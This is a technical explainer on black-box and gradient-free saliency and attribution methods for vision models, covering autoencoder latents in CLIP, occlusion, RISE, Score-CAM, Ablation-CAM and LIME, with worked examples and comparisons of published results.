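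The autoencoder processes one patch at a time, so a latent has an activation map just as a neuron does. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the patches where it is most active. But attention has already mixed information between patches before the autoencoder receives them. Although latents separate patterns more cleanly than neurons do, a latent can still be active at one patch because of something in another.

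### The latent that peaks on the floor

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, looked for latents that this practice would lead people to misinterpret. They studied a version of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, and trained an autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet. Some latents activated most strongly on patches scattered over unrelated parts of the image.

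To explain such a latent, they map its effective receptive field, the patches that drive its activation in a particular image. Kim and colleagues, who extended this work, call it the instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF. For latent k and image I, it is

iERF_k(I) = {(p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p ∈ I},

where p is a patch and A is the share of the latent's activation z_k that an attribution method assigns to that patch. The definition therefore fixes the score, which is the latent's activation, but leaves the method open. If A is the fall in activation when p is hidden, the iERF is an occlusion map. Zhou and colleagues' measured receptive fields averaged such maps over many images, whereas an iERF describes only one.

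A latent in layer 22, which Han and colleagues named "Despair", has its highest activation on a patch of background floor. Its iERF heat map highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They state that the latent is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. The heat map makes the pills a good candidate for the cause, but it can't show that the latent requires both the pills and the face. Testing that would take versions of the image with the pills hidden, with the face hidden, and with everything hidden except one of the two. If both are required, the latent should be inactive in all of these versions, as Tanaka's pear-shape cell was when he presented one part alone.

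Another latent in layer 22 seems to respond to the number three. According to Kim and colleagues, its most active patches have no obvious theme, while the iERFs mark three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The pattern is striking, but people are good at finding a theme that fits only three images.

The iERF can also be drawn for the class token. One class-token latent responded to green areas across the whole scene, which the "most active patch" could not have shown. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) also trained an autoencoder on a transformer's class token and used a gradient-based map to connect the latents to image regions.

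Han and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by inspecting 100 latents by hand in each of several layers and counting those whose most active patches didn't match the iERF. The few mismatches before layer 9 all involved the class token. Mismatches were most common in layer 22, at about 14 of the 100 latents. If those latents are typical, the true share in that layer could plausibly be from 9% to 22%. The count also depends on the iERF being right, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling was subjective.

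Finding the region that drives a latent doesn't settle what the latent represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that latents for texture and colour can be active in the same places, because the same patterns have both. Its method changes the model's activations along a latent's direction and reconstructs the image to show what changed. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, a related method increases one latent while the vision model processes an empty image, then asks a language model what it sees. Both methods need more than forward access, because they have to write activations into the model as well as read them.

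### Recovering the activation patch by patch

Han and colleagues tested their maps with insertion curves that start from a blank image, using the latent's own activation as the score. They compared five rankings in layers 9, 16 and 22:

- Activation ranking puts the patches where the latent is most active first.
- The gradient ranking uses the rate at which the latent changes with each patch's pixels.
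- Integrated gradients adds up such gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- AttnLRP starts from the latent's activation and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards to the image, with special rules for attention.
- KernelSHAP hides random sets of patches and fits a weight for each patch to the resulting activations.

Kim and colleagues report that AttnLRP performed best, with integrated gradients close behind, and that the attribution methods generally did better than activation ranking. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for latents whose activation map looked right.

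KernelSHAP, the only one of the four attribution methods that doesn't need gradients, did worse than AttnLRP. How much worse is unclear, because the results are plotted as curves and neither paper's text gives the areas under them. The papers also don't report how many queries KernelSHAP used, and its estimates improve with more queries. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether KernelSHAP suits transformers poorly or had too few queries.

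This version of CLIP uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a square image 224 pixels wide has 16 × 16 = 256 of them. An ordinary regression with one weight for each patch needs at least 256 altered images, and usually many more to average out interactions between patches. By comparison, AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass for each latent.

The gap narrows when we want maps for many latents on the same image. Each forward run gives the activations of every latent, so one set of 2,000 altered images could produce maps for 1,000 latents, an average of two runs per latent. The backward methods have to start again for every latent, which Han and colleagues mention as a limitation. The forward approach loses this advantage if each latent needs its own set of altered images.

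AttnLRP produces many numbers for each patch, one per channel, and Kim and colleagues rank the patches by the square root of the sum of these numbers' squares. This discards the signs, so a patch that suppresses the latent can rank as highly as one that excites it. In an example they use for a related problem, one source has the values 1 and −1 and another has 0.4 and 0.4. The second source ranks higher when the values are added (0.8 against 0), but the first ranks higher when the root of the summed squares is used (1.41 against 0.57).

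### Why covering the brightest patch proves little

Han and colleagues also tried deletion, but left out the results because every method got the same score. The latent dropped to zero as soon as the first patches were removed, whichever ranking selected them. This includes activation ranking, so covering the supposedly irrelevant patch of floor also brought the latent to zero.

The three-patch example complicates the claim that an active patch often accompanies the cause without being part of it. Painting the floor grey could change the weight the floor patch gives to the pills and lower the activation there, even though the pills were still visible. The floor would then be necessary for the activation at that position without containing any of the evidence a person would recognise.

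The latent's activation threshold adds to the effect. Suppose the evidence for a latent adds up to 3.0 and the autoencoder subtracts a learned offset of 2.5 before applying ReLU. The activation is 0.5, so losing a sixth of the evidence reduces it to zero. A deletion curve for such a latent drops immediately, whichever important patch is removed first.

The evidence for these maps comes almost entirely from sufficiency. The 2025 paper calls its explanations causal, but Kim and colleagues are more careful and say they don't claim formal causal identification.

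### A test with blurred patches

Sharma ran a test to locate the evidence without gradients, though on a convolutional network. ConvNeXt-Tiny had learned to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, and its final layers produce a 7 by 7 grid of activation vectors. Sharma picked eight latents with recognisable themes and took the 50 patches that activated each one most. For every patch, he blurred the matching part of the photograph and recorded the latent's activation at the same position. He then repeated this with a random patch from the same photograph, and with blocks of 3 by 3 patches.

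| Blurred area | Fall in activation, around the peak | Fall in activation, random area |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0.310 | 0.033 |
| 3 by 3 patches | 1.578 | 0.286 |

Blurring the peak patch had about nine times the effect of blurring a random one, so the activation map pointed to roughly the right place. But blurring its neighbours as well had five times the effect of blurring the peak patch alone, so most of the evidence lay outside the patch that a viewer would normally see. For a latent that responded to the windows of business jets, blurring the peak patch caused a fall of 0.132, only slightly more than the 0.070 from blurring a random patch. Blurring the larger block caused a fall of 1.625 around the peak patch and 0.372 around the random one.

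These eight latents may not be typical, because Sharma chose them for being easy to interpret. Blurring nine of the 49 patches also removes up to 18% of the photograph, which makes the location less precise.

The region that drives a latent can affect the prediction for reasons that have little to do with the latent. Blurring the 3 by 3 block lowered the correct aircraft's class score by 4.503 and changed the predicted family in 22% of cases. When Sharma instead set the latent to zero across the whole grid, the score fell by only 0.098 and no prediction changed.

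### Thresholded maps in multimodal models

*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also uses the activation-map shortcut, but in LLaVA, a model that combines vision and language. In LLaVA, a vision transformer encodes the image and passes the patches to a language model as tokens. The researchers looked for the neurons in the language model that contribute most to a particular word in the caption, such as "hat".

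To locate these neurons in the image, they arrange the activations at the image tokens into a square and enlarge it by bilinear interpolation. They average the maps of the top 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and keep the values above the 95th percentile. Like Otsu's method, this threshold always highlights something, in this case about 5% of the image. In the example they show, a man in a yellow hat, the highlighted areas match the words well.

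In a vision-language model, information from different image patches is mixed twice. The vision transformer mixes it first, and then the language model's attention mixes it again, passing information only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the patches are ordered row by row from the top, a neuron can be active near the bottom of the image because of something near the top.

Pan and colleagues' other experiments don't test whether the highlighted region drives the neurons. They shuffled the image tokens before the language model received them and found that many of the same neurons still contributed most to each word. This result is about which neurons matter, and the vision transformer had already processed the tokens before they were shuffled. They also added noise to the neurons' output weights and showed that the captions changed, which is evidence that the neurons affect the output.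 In neither experiment did they hide the highlighted region of the image to see whether the neurons' activations fell.

The method can't be applied to InstructBLIP, the other model in the study, because InstructBLIP condenses each image into 32 tokens that don't form a grid of patches. Pan and colleagues therefore made maps only for LLaVA.

### When the activation map is good enough

In a convolutional network, the map is a reasonable guide when the neuron's receptive field is small compared with the precision we need. In a transformer, it is safest for patch tokens in early layers. Even in layer 22 of CLIP, Han and colleagues found no mismatch for about 86 of 100 latents, so the map will often be usable. It is least reliable for latents that seem to represent something abstract or involve several objects, and it can't be used for the class token.

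A patch of wall that stores global information can produce a tidy bright spot, so such a spot doesn't prove that a map is right. A check that needs only forward access starts by keeping the highlighted region and replacing everything else with a fill. If most of the activation survives, the region contains enough evidence to explain it. If the activation disappears, the next step is to cover other parts of the original image one at a time to find those that reduce it. On a 16 by 16 grid, blocks of 4 by 4 patches divide the image into 16 parts, so the check takes 18 runs, including the original image.

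It helps to record two numbers in each run, the activation at the original peak and the highest activation anywhere on the map. If covering the floor lowers only the first, the peak has just moved to another patch, and the evidence is still visible. If covering the pills lowers both, the pills are a much better candidate for the cause.

Covering one block at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, such as the two wheels. The first step avoids this problem because keeping only the floor hides both wheels. However, the activation may also disappear because the fill makes the image too unnatural, so it is worth repeating the test with a blurred background before rejecting the map.

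## How do occlusion and random masks yield a saliency map without gradients?

Zeiler and Fergus slide a grey square over the image and measure how far the class probability falls at each position. Giving each pixel the average fall over the squares that covered it produces a saliency map. The map depends on the size of the square, which the researcher has to guess. A small square may leave enough of an object visible to keep the probability high, and a large one blurs the map.

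A square also hides only one connected area, so it misses redundant evidence. In the wheel example, the score is 10 with both wheels visible, 9 with one and 0 with none, so covering one wheel at a time lowers the score by only 1.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), by Petsiuk and colleagues, uses random masks that each hide about half of the image in scattered pieces. Some masks hide both wheels at once.

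### From an expected score to a sum of masks

Let M be a random mask that equals 1 at the pixels it keeps and 0 at the pixels it hides. Multiplying the image I by the mask, pixel by pixel, gives the masked image I ⊙ M, and f(I ⊙ M) is its score. RISE defines the importance of a pixel λ as the expected score given that the mask keeps λ:

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1].

Written out over every possible mask m, this is

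S(λ) = Σ_m f(I ⊙ m) × P(M = m | M(λ) = 1).

A mask that hides λ has a conditional probability of zero. A mask that keeps λ has a conditional probability of P(M = m)/p, where p is the chance that a mask keeps any given pixel. Since m(λ) is either 0 or 1, multiplying by it covers both cases:

S(λ) = (1/p) × Σ_m f(I ⊙ m) × m(λ) × P(M = m).

There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws N of them at random and takes an average:

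S(λ) ≈ (1/(pN)) × Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ).

The saliency map is the sum of the masks, each multiplied by the score of the image it produced. Masks that keep the important parts of the image get high scores, so they contribute more to the map.

In the wheel example, suppose each region has a one-half chance of being visible, so all eight masks are equally likely. Four of them keep wheel A, with scores of 10, 10, 9 and 9, so A's importance is the average, 9.5. Wheel B also gets 9.5. The four masks that keep the sky score 10, 9, 9 and 0, so the sky gets 7.0.

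The sky has no effect on the score, but its importance is 7.0, the mean score over all eight masks. Any irrelevant region gets this mean score, so only differences within the map are meaningful. A colour scale starting at zero would make the sky look about three-quarters as important as a wheel.

A region's height above the mean has a simple interpretation:

S(λ) − mean score = (1 − p) × (average score with λ visible − average score with λ hidden).

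For wheel A, this is 0.5 × (9.5 − 4.5) = 2.5. Hiding A lowers the score by 5 points on average, compared with 1 point in the sliding-square test, because half of the masks already hide B.

This result depends on p. Hiding A lowers the score by 1 point if B is visible and by 9 if it isn't, so the average drop is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 9. If masks keep 90% of the regions (p = 0.9), the average drop is 1.8, close to A's necessity of 1. If they keep only 10% (p = 0.1), it is 8.2, close to A's sufficiency of 9. RISE with p = 0.5 measures a mixture of the two.

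### How RISE draws its masks

The simplest random mask would keep or hide each pixel independently. Petsiuk and colleagues reject this for two reasons. Slight changes to pixel values can sharply alter a network's score, and a 224 by 224 image has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ such masks, so a good estimate would need many more samples. They build each mask from a coarse grid instead:

1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability one-half.
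2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which makes each cell 32 pixels wide and softens its edges.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

The soft edges avoid sharp outlines that the classifier could mistake for objects. The random shift moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask, so the finished map doesn't show the grid. Interpolation also leaves many pixels partly dimmed, with mask values between 0 and 1, so the formula still gives a weighted average of scores, but not exactly the expected score given that the mask keeps the pixel.

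Petsiuk and colleagues settled by experiment on 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The runs are independent, so a computer can process them in large batches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the method "embarrassingly parallel" for this reason.

One set of runs also gives a map for every class, because each run produces all the class probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues used these maps to find out why ResNet-50 had predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep. The network had recognised only the white sheep and mistaken the black one for a cow.

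Large studies still require a lot of computation. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) left RISE and occlusion out of one test because it had 378,830 images for each network. At 8,000 masks per image, RISE would have needed about 3 billion runs per network.

### How RISE compared with LIME and Grad-CAM

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Their occlusion method slid a 64 by 64 square across the image 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs of the model if the square stays inside the image. LIME hides random sets of superpixels and fits a weight to each superpixel. Grad-CAM adds up the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, weighted using gradients.

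| Method | Altered images | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | none (uses gradients) | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 8,000 or 4,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best result in every column (lower is better for deletion area, and higher is better for insertion area). But on VGG-16 deletion it beat LIME by only 0.0034, and its result had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. RISE also used four to eight times as many altered images as LIME, so the table doesn't show which method would win if both used the same number.

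They also ran the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box a person drew around the object. This comparison didn't include LIME or Grad-CAM. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, RISE scored a hit 87.3% of the time with VGG-16, against 80.0% for the best white-box method. With ResNet-50 it reached 88.9%, slightly behind two white-box methods at 90.6% and 89.2%. On MSCOCO, a harder collection, RISE again led with VGG-16 (50.7% against 49.6%) and came third with ResNet-50 (55.6% against 58.4% and 57.4%).

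Li and colleagues later repeated the insertion test on newer versions of these two collections. RISE did best with VGG-16, Grad-CAM did best with ResNet-50, and both beat the sliding square. However, RISE's maps had diffuse noise in the background, and RISE did worst when Li and colleagues measured how much of each map's salient area lay on the object. They counted every pixel above half the map's maximum as salient.

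Li and colleagues suggest that masked images are too unlike natural photographs. The offset in RISE's maps could also be a cause, because Li and colleagues' formulas, as written, don't subtract it. In the wheel example, half the maximum is 4.75, so the sky's 7.0 would count as salient, along with the rest of the image.

### Sampling noise

The error in an average of N random values shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. With 100 masks, RISE's estimate for wheel A is typically off by about 0.95, and the gap between A and the sky, which should be 2.5, is typically off by 1.1. With 10,000 masks, the typical error in the gap falls to 0.11.

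Much of this noise is avoidable. RISE divides by pN, the average number of masks expected to keep a pixel, rather than by the actual number. If 55 of 100 masks keep wheel A instead of 50, its importance rises from about 9.5 to 10.5 purely by chance. Dividing by the actual count, as Bonnar and colleagues did for their Bubbles maps, cuts the typical error for wheel A from 0.95 to about 0.07, and for the sky from 0.91 to 0.57. Another option is to pair every mask with its negative, so that each region is visible in exactly half of the images.

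*GeoXplain* (2026) compared RISE maps of weather-forecasting models made from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between two maps was only about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. If the variance of the noise falls as 1/N, where N is the number of masks, the correlation should follow N/(N + k) for some constant k. Setting k to 482 fits both results. By this formula, a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks and 0.95 about 9,200. These figures are rough because the tests covered only nine cases, but they are close to the numbers of masks that Petsiuk and colleagues chose for photographs.

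For many photographs, RISE maps do not converge even with more masks. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using up to 32,768 masks per run. They counted a map as converged if the three versions were close enough to each other, and only 389 of the 1,000 met this criterion. They set the cutoff at the peak of a histogram of distances and checked it by eye, so the exact share is somewhat arbitrary.

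One of the failures was a photograph of several goldfish, whose three maps never came near the cutoff. Brunke and colleagues suggest that a mask hiding half the image nearly always leaves at least one fish visible, so almost every masked image scores highly. If every score were 0.9, RISE's sum would only record how often each pixel was visible. With 8,000 masks, this would produce random differences of about 0.01 between pixels, enough to hide a real difference of the same size. Lowering p to 0.1 made the goldfish maps converge, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. This agrees with the wheel calculation, in which redundant parts stand out more when most of the image is hidden.

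Petsiuk and colleagues found very little variation between runs. Their insertion result for ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.0006. But that result is an average over a whole set of images, so the errors of individual maps largely cancel out, and the maps for single photographs could still be unstable.

Researchers have also tried to calculate in advance how many masks are needed. *RELAX* (2021) randomly masks an image and scores each masked version by how similar the network's internal representation stays to that of the original. It gives an upper limit on the error for a given number of masks, but the actual error on ten test images was far below this limit. *REPEAT* (2024) notes that RELAX uses 3,000 masks and argues that fewer are enough when the similarity scores vary little between masks. This is true of the absolute error, but when the scores barely vary, the differences between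 regions are also small, so ranking the regions may be no easier.

### Grid size, fill and mask shape

A fixed number of queries limits how detailed the map can be, even with a finer grid. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats each query as a message that carries a limited amount of information about which regions matter. If k of d regions matter, there are "d choose k" possible answers, and identifying the right one takes log₂(d choose k) bits.

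On RISE's 7 by 7 grid, there are about 1.9 million ways to choose 5 cells, so identifying the right 5 takes 21 bits of information. On a 14 by 14 grid, the same area covers 20 cells, and identifying them takes about 90 bits. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if the queries supply less information than this, the chance of finding exactly the right set falls towards zero as the problem grows, however the scores are analysed.

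They also tested the effect of resolution with a toy model that summed the brightness of the pixels in an astronaut's face and added noise. With 300 queries, the recovered map was accurate when the image had far fewer than 150 superpixels, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the number of superpixels rose towards 300. They recovered the map by regression, so the thresholds may differ for RISE's weighted sum.

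Brunke and colleagues tried grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 on two photographs of dogs. Finer grids picked out the individual dogs more clearly, but they made the maps more consistent between runs for one photograph and less consistent for the other.

The software subtracts the average colour of the training images before RISE multiplies the image by the mask, so hidden pixels take on that colour. Brunke and colleagues also compared this fill with black, grey, white and a heavily blurred copy of the image. They used 16,384 masks and only photographs whose maps had converged, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain differences between fills. In one picture of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another.

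Brunke and colleagues conclude that the available methods "should not be used in practice". Noise alone does not seem to justify this conclusion, because a user can measure it by repeating the run and reduce it with better normalisation. The settings are a harder problem, because changing p or the fill changes the quantity that RISE estimates, so a map can only be interpreted alongside the settings that produced it.

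Other designs change what the masks hide. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) introduces VRISE, which replaces the square cells with the irregular polygons of a Voronoi mesh, made by scattering points and assigning each pixel to the nearest one. VRISE can draw masks from several meshes and blur their edges, which adds settings to choose. For vision transformers, Transformer Input Sampling removes a random subset of the patch tokens instead of painting over pixels, so it needs no fill colour. But it requires control over which tokens the model processes, which an ordinary image service doesn't offer.

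The 2018 design is still used with few changes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs RISE with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, as a control for methods that depend on a network's structure. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes the original formula, including the division by the average mask value. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, suggests saving time with stratified sampling (spreading the masks more evenly than chance would) and coarser masks. It warns that random masks may not match real tissue regions and that the transformer versions still need systematic validation.

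### Choosing the next square from the results so far

RISE generates all its masks in advance, so it uses as many queries on empty sky as on the object. In *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020) return to a single grey square but use earlier results to choose its next position and size.

Their method fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the fall in score for every position and size of the square, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It assumes that similar squares have similar effects. The method repeats four steps:

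1. Fit the Gaussian process to the squares tested so far.
2. For every possible square, calculate the expected improvement, which is how much it is expected to beat the best result so far. This is high where the model predicts a large effect or is very uncertain.
3. Cover the image with the most promising square and run the classifier.
4. Add the result to the data.

After 200 queries, the Gaussian process's predictions serve as the saliency map. Testing every pixel position in a 224 by 224 image with all eight sizes, from 50 to 150 pixels wide, would take 401,408 queries.

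Mokuwe and colleagues tested the method with VGG-16 on 500 ImageNet photographs, measuring the share of each saliency map's total that fell inside a box around the object. The method scored better than a systematic search with the square and about as well as several gradient-based methods. They didn't compare it with RISE.

The systematic search did worst, which is odd because the Gaussian process is meant to approximate it. This may be because expected improvement concentrates the queries around the largest effect, which gives a map with a single smooth peak. Such a map does well on this measure if the peak is on the object, even if it doesn't show everything the classifier used.

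Searching for a single peak works less well when the evidence is in several places. A square that covers one goldfish will hardly change the score if others remain visible. The largest square covers 45% of the image and might hide them all, but it would barely narrow down where they are.

The 200 queries also have to run one after another, because each square depends on the earlier results. RISE's 8,000 runs can be done in batches, so the difference in waiting time may be much smaller than the difference in queries. Using fewer queries matters most when a service charges per query or limits their number.

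### Estimating a gradient from noisy copies

Black-box queries can also estimate the gradient itself. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does this with the likelihood-ratio method, which adds random noise to the whole image instead of hiding parts of it.

For a single pixel with value x, let z be noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, the score changes roughly in a straight line:

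f(x + z) ≈ f(x) + z × f′(x).

Multiplying both sides by z gives f(x) × z + z² × f′(x). Over many random draws, the first term averages to zero and the second to σ² × f′(x), so dividing by σ² leaves the gradient f′(x). The same works for a whole image if every pixel gets independent noise. With n noisy copies,

gradient ≈ (1/(nσ²)) × Σ_i f(x + z_i) × z_i.

Like RISE, this method multiplies each random pattern by the score it produced and adds up the results. But the noise averages to zero, whereas a RISE mask averages to p, so an irrelevant pixel gets zero here and the mean score in RISE. Subtracting p from every mask value would remove RISE's offset and give each wheel 2.5 and the sky 0.

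The noise has to be small for the straight-line approximation to hold. With a larger σ, the method estimates the average gradient over a wide range of noisy images instead of the gradient at the original. But if the noise is too small, the estimate varies too much. The term f(x) × z averages to zero only slowly and adds f(x)²/(nσ²) to the variance of the estimate, so halving σ makes this part of the variance four times larger.

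Zhang and colleagues reduce the variance by adding noise to only one random rectangle at a time, so each pixel's estimate is less affected by noise in the rest of the image. They divide the estimate by q, the probability that a pixel is inside the rectangle, to correct for the copies in which that pixel is unchanged.

Each estimate used 1,000 copies, whereas RISE used 8,000 masks. A colour image of this size has 150,528 values, so 1,000 scores can't determine the gradient accurately. An estimate's accuracy is its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 100% when the two point in the same direction and 0% when they are unrelated. When noise was not added in rectangles, the similarity was 7.8% with 1,000 copies, 11.4% with 10,000 and 20.5% with 100,000. Adding noise in rectangles a tenth of the image's size raised it to 38.5%.

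The resulting maps nevertheless did well on insertion and deletion. Zhang and colleagues tested four gradient-based methods on four networks, using 1,000 photographs that all the networks classified correctly. Estimated gradients gave better results than true gradients in all 32 comparisons. The best combination, which used integrated gradients, also beat RISE on every network. On ResNet-18, its insertion area was 64.8% against RISE's 60.3%, and its deletion area was 10.3% against 13.3%.

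The estimates only loosely resemble the true gradient, so accuracy can't explain why these maps work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise has a smoothing effect, which is plausible because averaging over many noisy copies removes fine detail that may matter little to the prediction. Comparing only the number of copies may also make the method look too favourable next to RISE. Integrated gradients uses 50 points along a path, and if each point needs its own 1,000 copies, one map takes 50,000 queries.

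### Masking with the network's own activation maps

With forward access, a researcher can replace random masks with patterns from inside the network. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM both do this, and both are variations on Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM computes

map = ReLU(Σ_k a_k A_k),

where A_k is the activation map of neuron k in a late convolutional layer, and the weight a_k is the average gradient of the class score over that map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM keep this sum but find the weights without gradients.

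Score-CAM enlarges each neuron's activation map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask, which keeps the areas where the neuron is active visible and darkens the rest. The network then runs on the masked image, and the class score determines the neuron's weight. This tests sufficiency, because a neuron gets a high weight if the area where it is active is enough to support the prediction.

Ablation-CAM sets one neuron's activation map to zero at a time, leaving the image unchanged. Each neuron's weight is the resulting drop in the class score, as a fraction of the original score. This tests the necessity of neurons instead of image regions. The method needs slightly more than forward access because it changes activations.

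The number of runs depends on how many maps the layer has. According to Li and colleagues, the last convolutional layer has 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions in VGG-16 and 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 in ResNet-50. One run per map means 512 or 2,048 runs, fewer than RISE's 4,000 or 8,000. Ablation-CAM can also reuse the earlier layers' results and recompute only the layers after the change. Neither method has sampling noise, because neither uses random masks.

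Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM both depend on a neuron's activation map covering the image region that causes the activation. If a transformer's neuron is active on the floor because of pills elsewhere in the picture, Score-CAM will keep the floor and hide the pills. The prediction will probably fail, and the neuron will get a low weight even if it matters. Ablation-CAM may give the same neuron a high weight, and the saliency map will then highlight the floor.

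Ablation-CAM also has the wheel problem, but among neurons. If two neurons respond to wheels and either one is enough for the prediction, switching off one barely changes the score, so both get low weights. Score-CAM avoids this because it tests each neuron's area on its own, and the mask from a neuron that responds to wheels keeps both wheels visible.

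## How do fitted models, Shapley values and variance measures divide credit among regions?

RISE averages the scores of randomly masked images. Several other methods also start from a list of masks and their scores, and work out how much of the score to credit to each region. Their definitions of credit differ most when regions are redundant or matter only in combination.

### LIME fits a linear model to the masks

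LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the network near one image with a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, apply it to images in five steps:

1. Cut the image into superpixels.
2. Draw random masks that keep some superpixels and turn the rest grey.
3. Run the classifier on every masked image and record the class probability.
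4. Give each masked image a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the list of visible superpixels.

If z_i is 1 when superpixel i is visible and 0 when it isn't, the linear model predicts

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d.

The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. Each masked image has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit only those. They used K = 10 for images and highlighted the superpixels with positive coefficients. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took them about ten minutes.

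The software that most people run differs a little from this description. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that it draws 1,000 masks by default, each keeping any given superpixel with probability one-half. It fills each hidden superpixel with its average colour, fits a coefficient for every superpixel, and usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest coefficients.

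### What a linear model can't express

In the wheel example (10 with both wheels visible, 9 with one, 0 with neither), fitting a linear model to all eight masks with equal weights gives a coefficient of 5 for each wheel, a coefficient of 0 for the sky, and an intercept of 2.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that when the weights are equal, a superpixel's coefficient is twice the difference between the mean score when it is visible and the overall mean score. For wheel A, that is 2 × (9.5 − 7) = 5. Given the same regions and masks, LIME with equal weights therefore ranks regions in the same order as RISE, but its coefficients don't include RISE's offset.

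The fitted model predicts 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 for the full image, where the true score is 10. It predicts 7 instead of 9 for a single wheel, and 2 instead of 0 for no wheels. It makes these errors because a linear model has to add the same amount for wheel A whether or not B is visible, but A adds 9 without B and 1 with it. If a and b are 1 when their wheels are visible and 0 otherwise, the true score is 9a + 9b − 8ab, and no coefficients in a linear model can reproduce the product ab.

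Weighting the masks by closeness reduces the error near the original image but changes the importance scores. With the default weights that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, the same fit gives each wheel about 2.8 and predicts 10.6 for the full image. It also gives the sky −0.06, although the sky has no effect on the output. If the weights fall so steeply that the fit uses only the original and the images with one region hidden, each wheel gets 1, which is its necessity. The width of the weighting, which users rarely change, can therefore move a wheel's importance from 5 to 1.

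Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when the network is strongly non-linear even close to the image. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled scores. For the wheels, the unweighted fit accounts for 76% of the variance in the scores. They also point out that some behaviour can't be explained this way however good the fit, such as a classifier calling every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because hiding superpixels one set at a time can't reveal a property of the whole image.

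### The choice of superpixels

Before LIME queries the model, a segmentation program divides the image into regions called superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui studied how this division affects LIME's coefficients, using a detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape falls inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape spans p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). With five superpixels, that is 0.06 each, or 0.31 in total, so a finer segmentation makes the same evidence look much weaker. Their experiments on a handwritten digit matched the formula.

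Another problem is that the default fill, a superpixel's average colour, may change almost nothing, because superpixels are by design nearly uniform in colour. The plain red part of a stop sign would stay red, so its coefficient could be close to zero even if the classifier relied on it.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared segmentation programs on 85 microscope images of malaria-infected blood cells that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They measured how much LIME's top superpixel overlapped with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quickshift, LIME's default, scored 0.52, Felzenszwalb's method 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and Compact-Watershed 0.98.

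Tuning Quickshift's settings raised its score from 0.52 to 0.89, so the settings mattered about as much as the program. Because Schallner and colleagues tuned the programs to maximise overlap with the marked areas, the scores measure how closely a superpixel can fit a parasite's outline, not whether the network used only the parasite. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users draw the regions themselves, because automatic superpixels often fail on noisy images and partly covered objects. The resulting regions are more meaningful, but the user's expectations can influence the explanation.

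### Do two runs agree?

LIME draws its masks at random, so running it twice can produce different explanations. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports an image for which two runs had a similarity below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though each used 16,384 masks.

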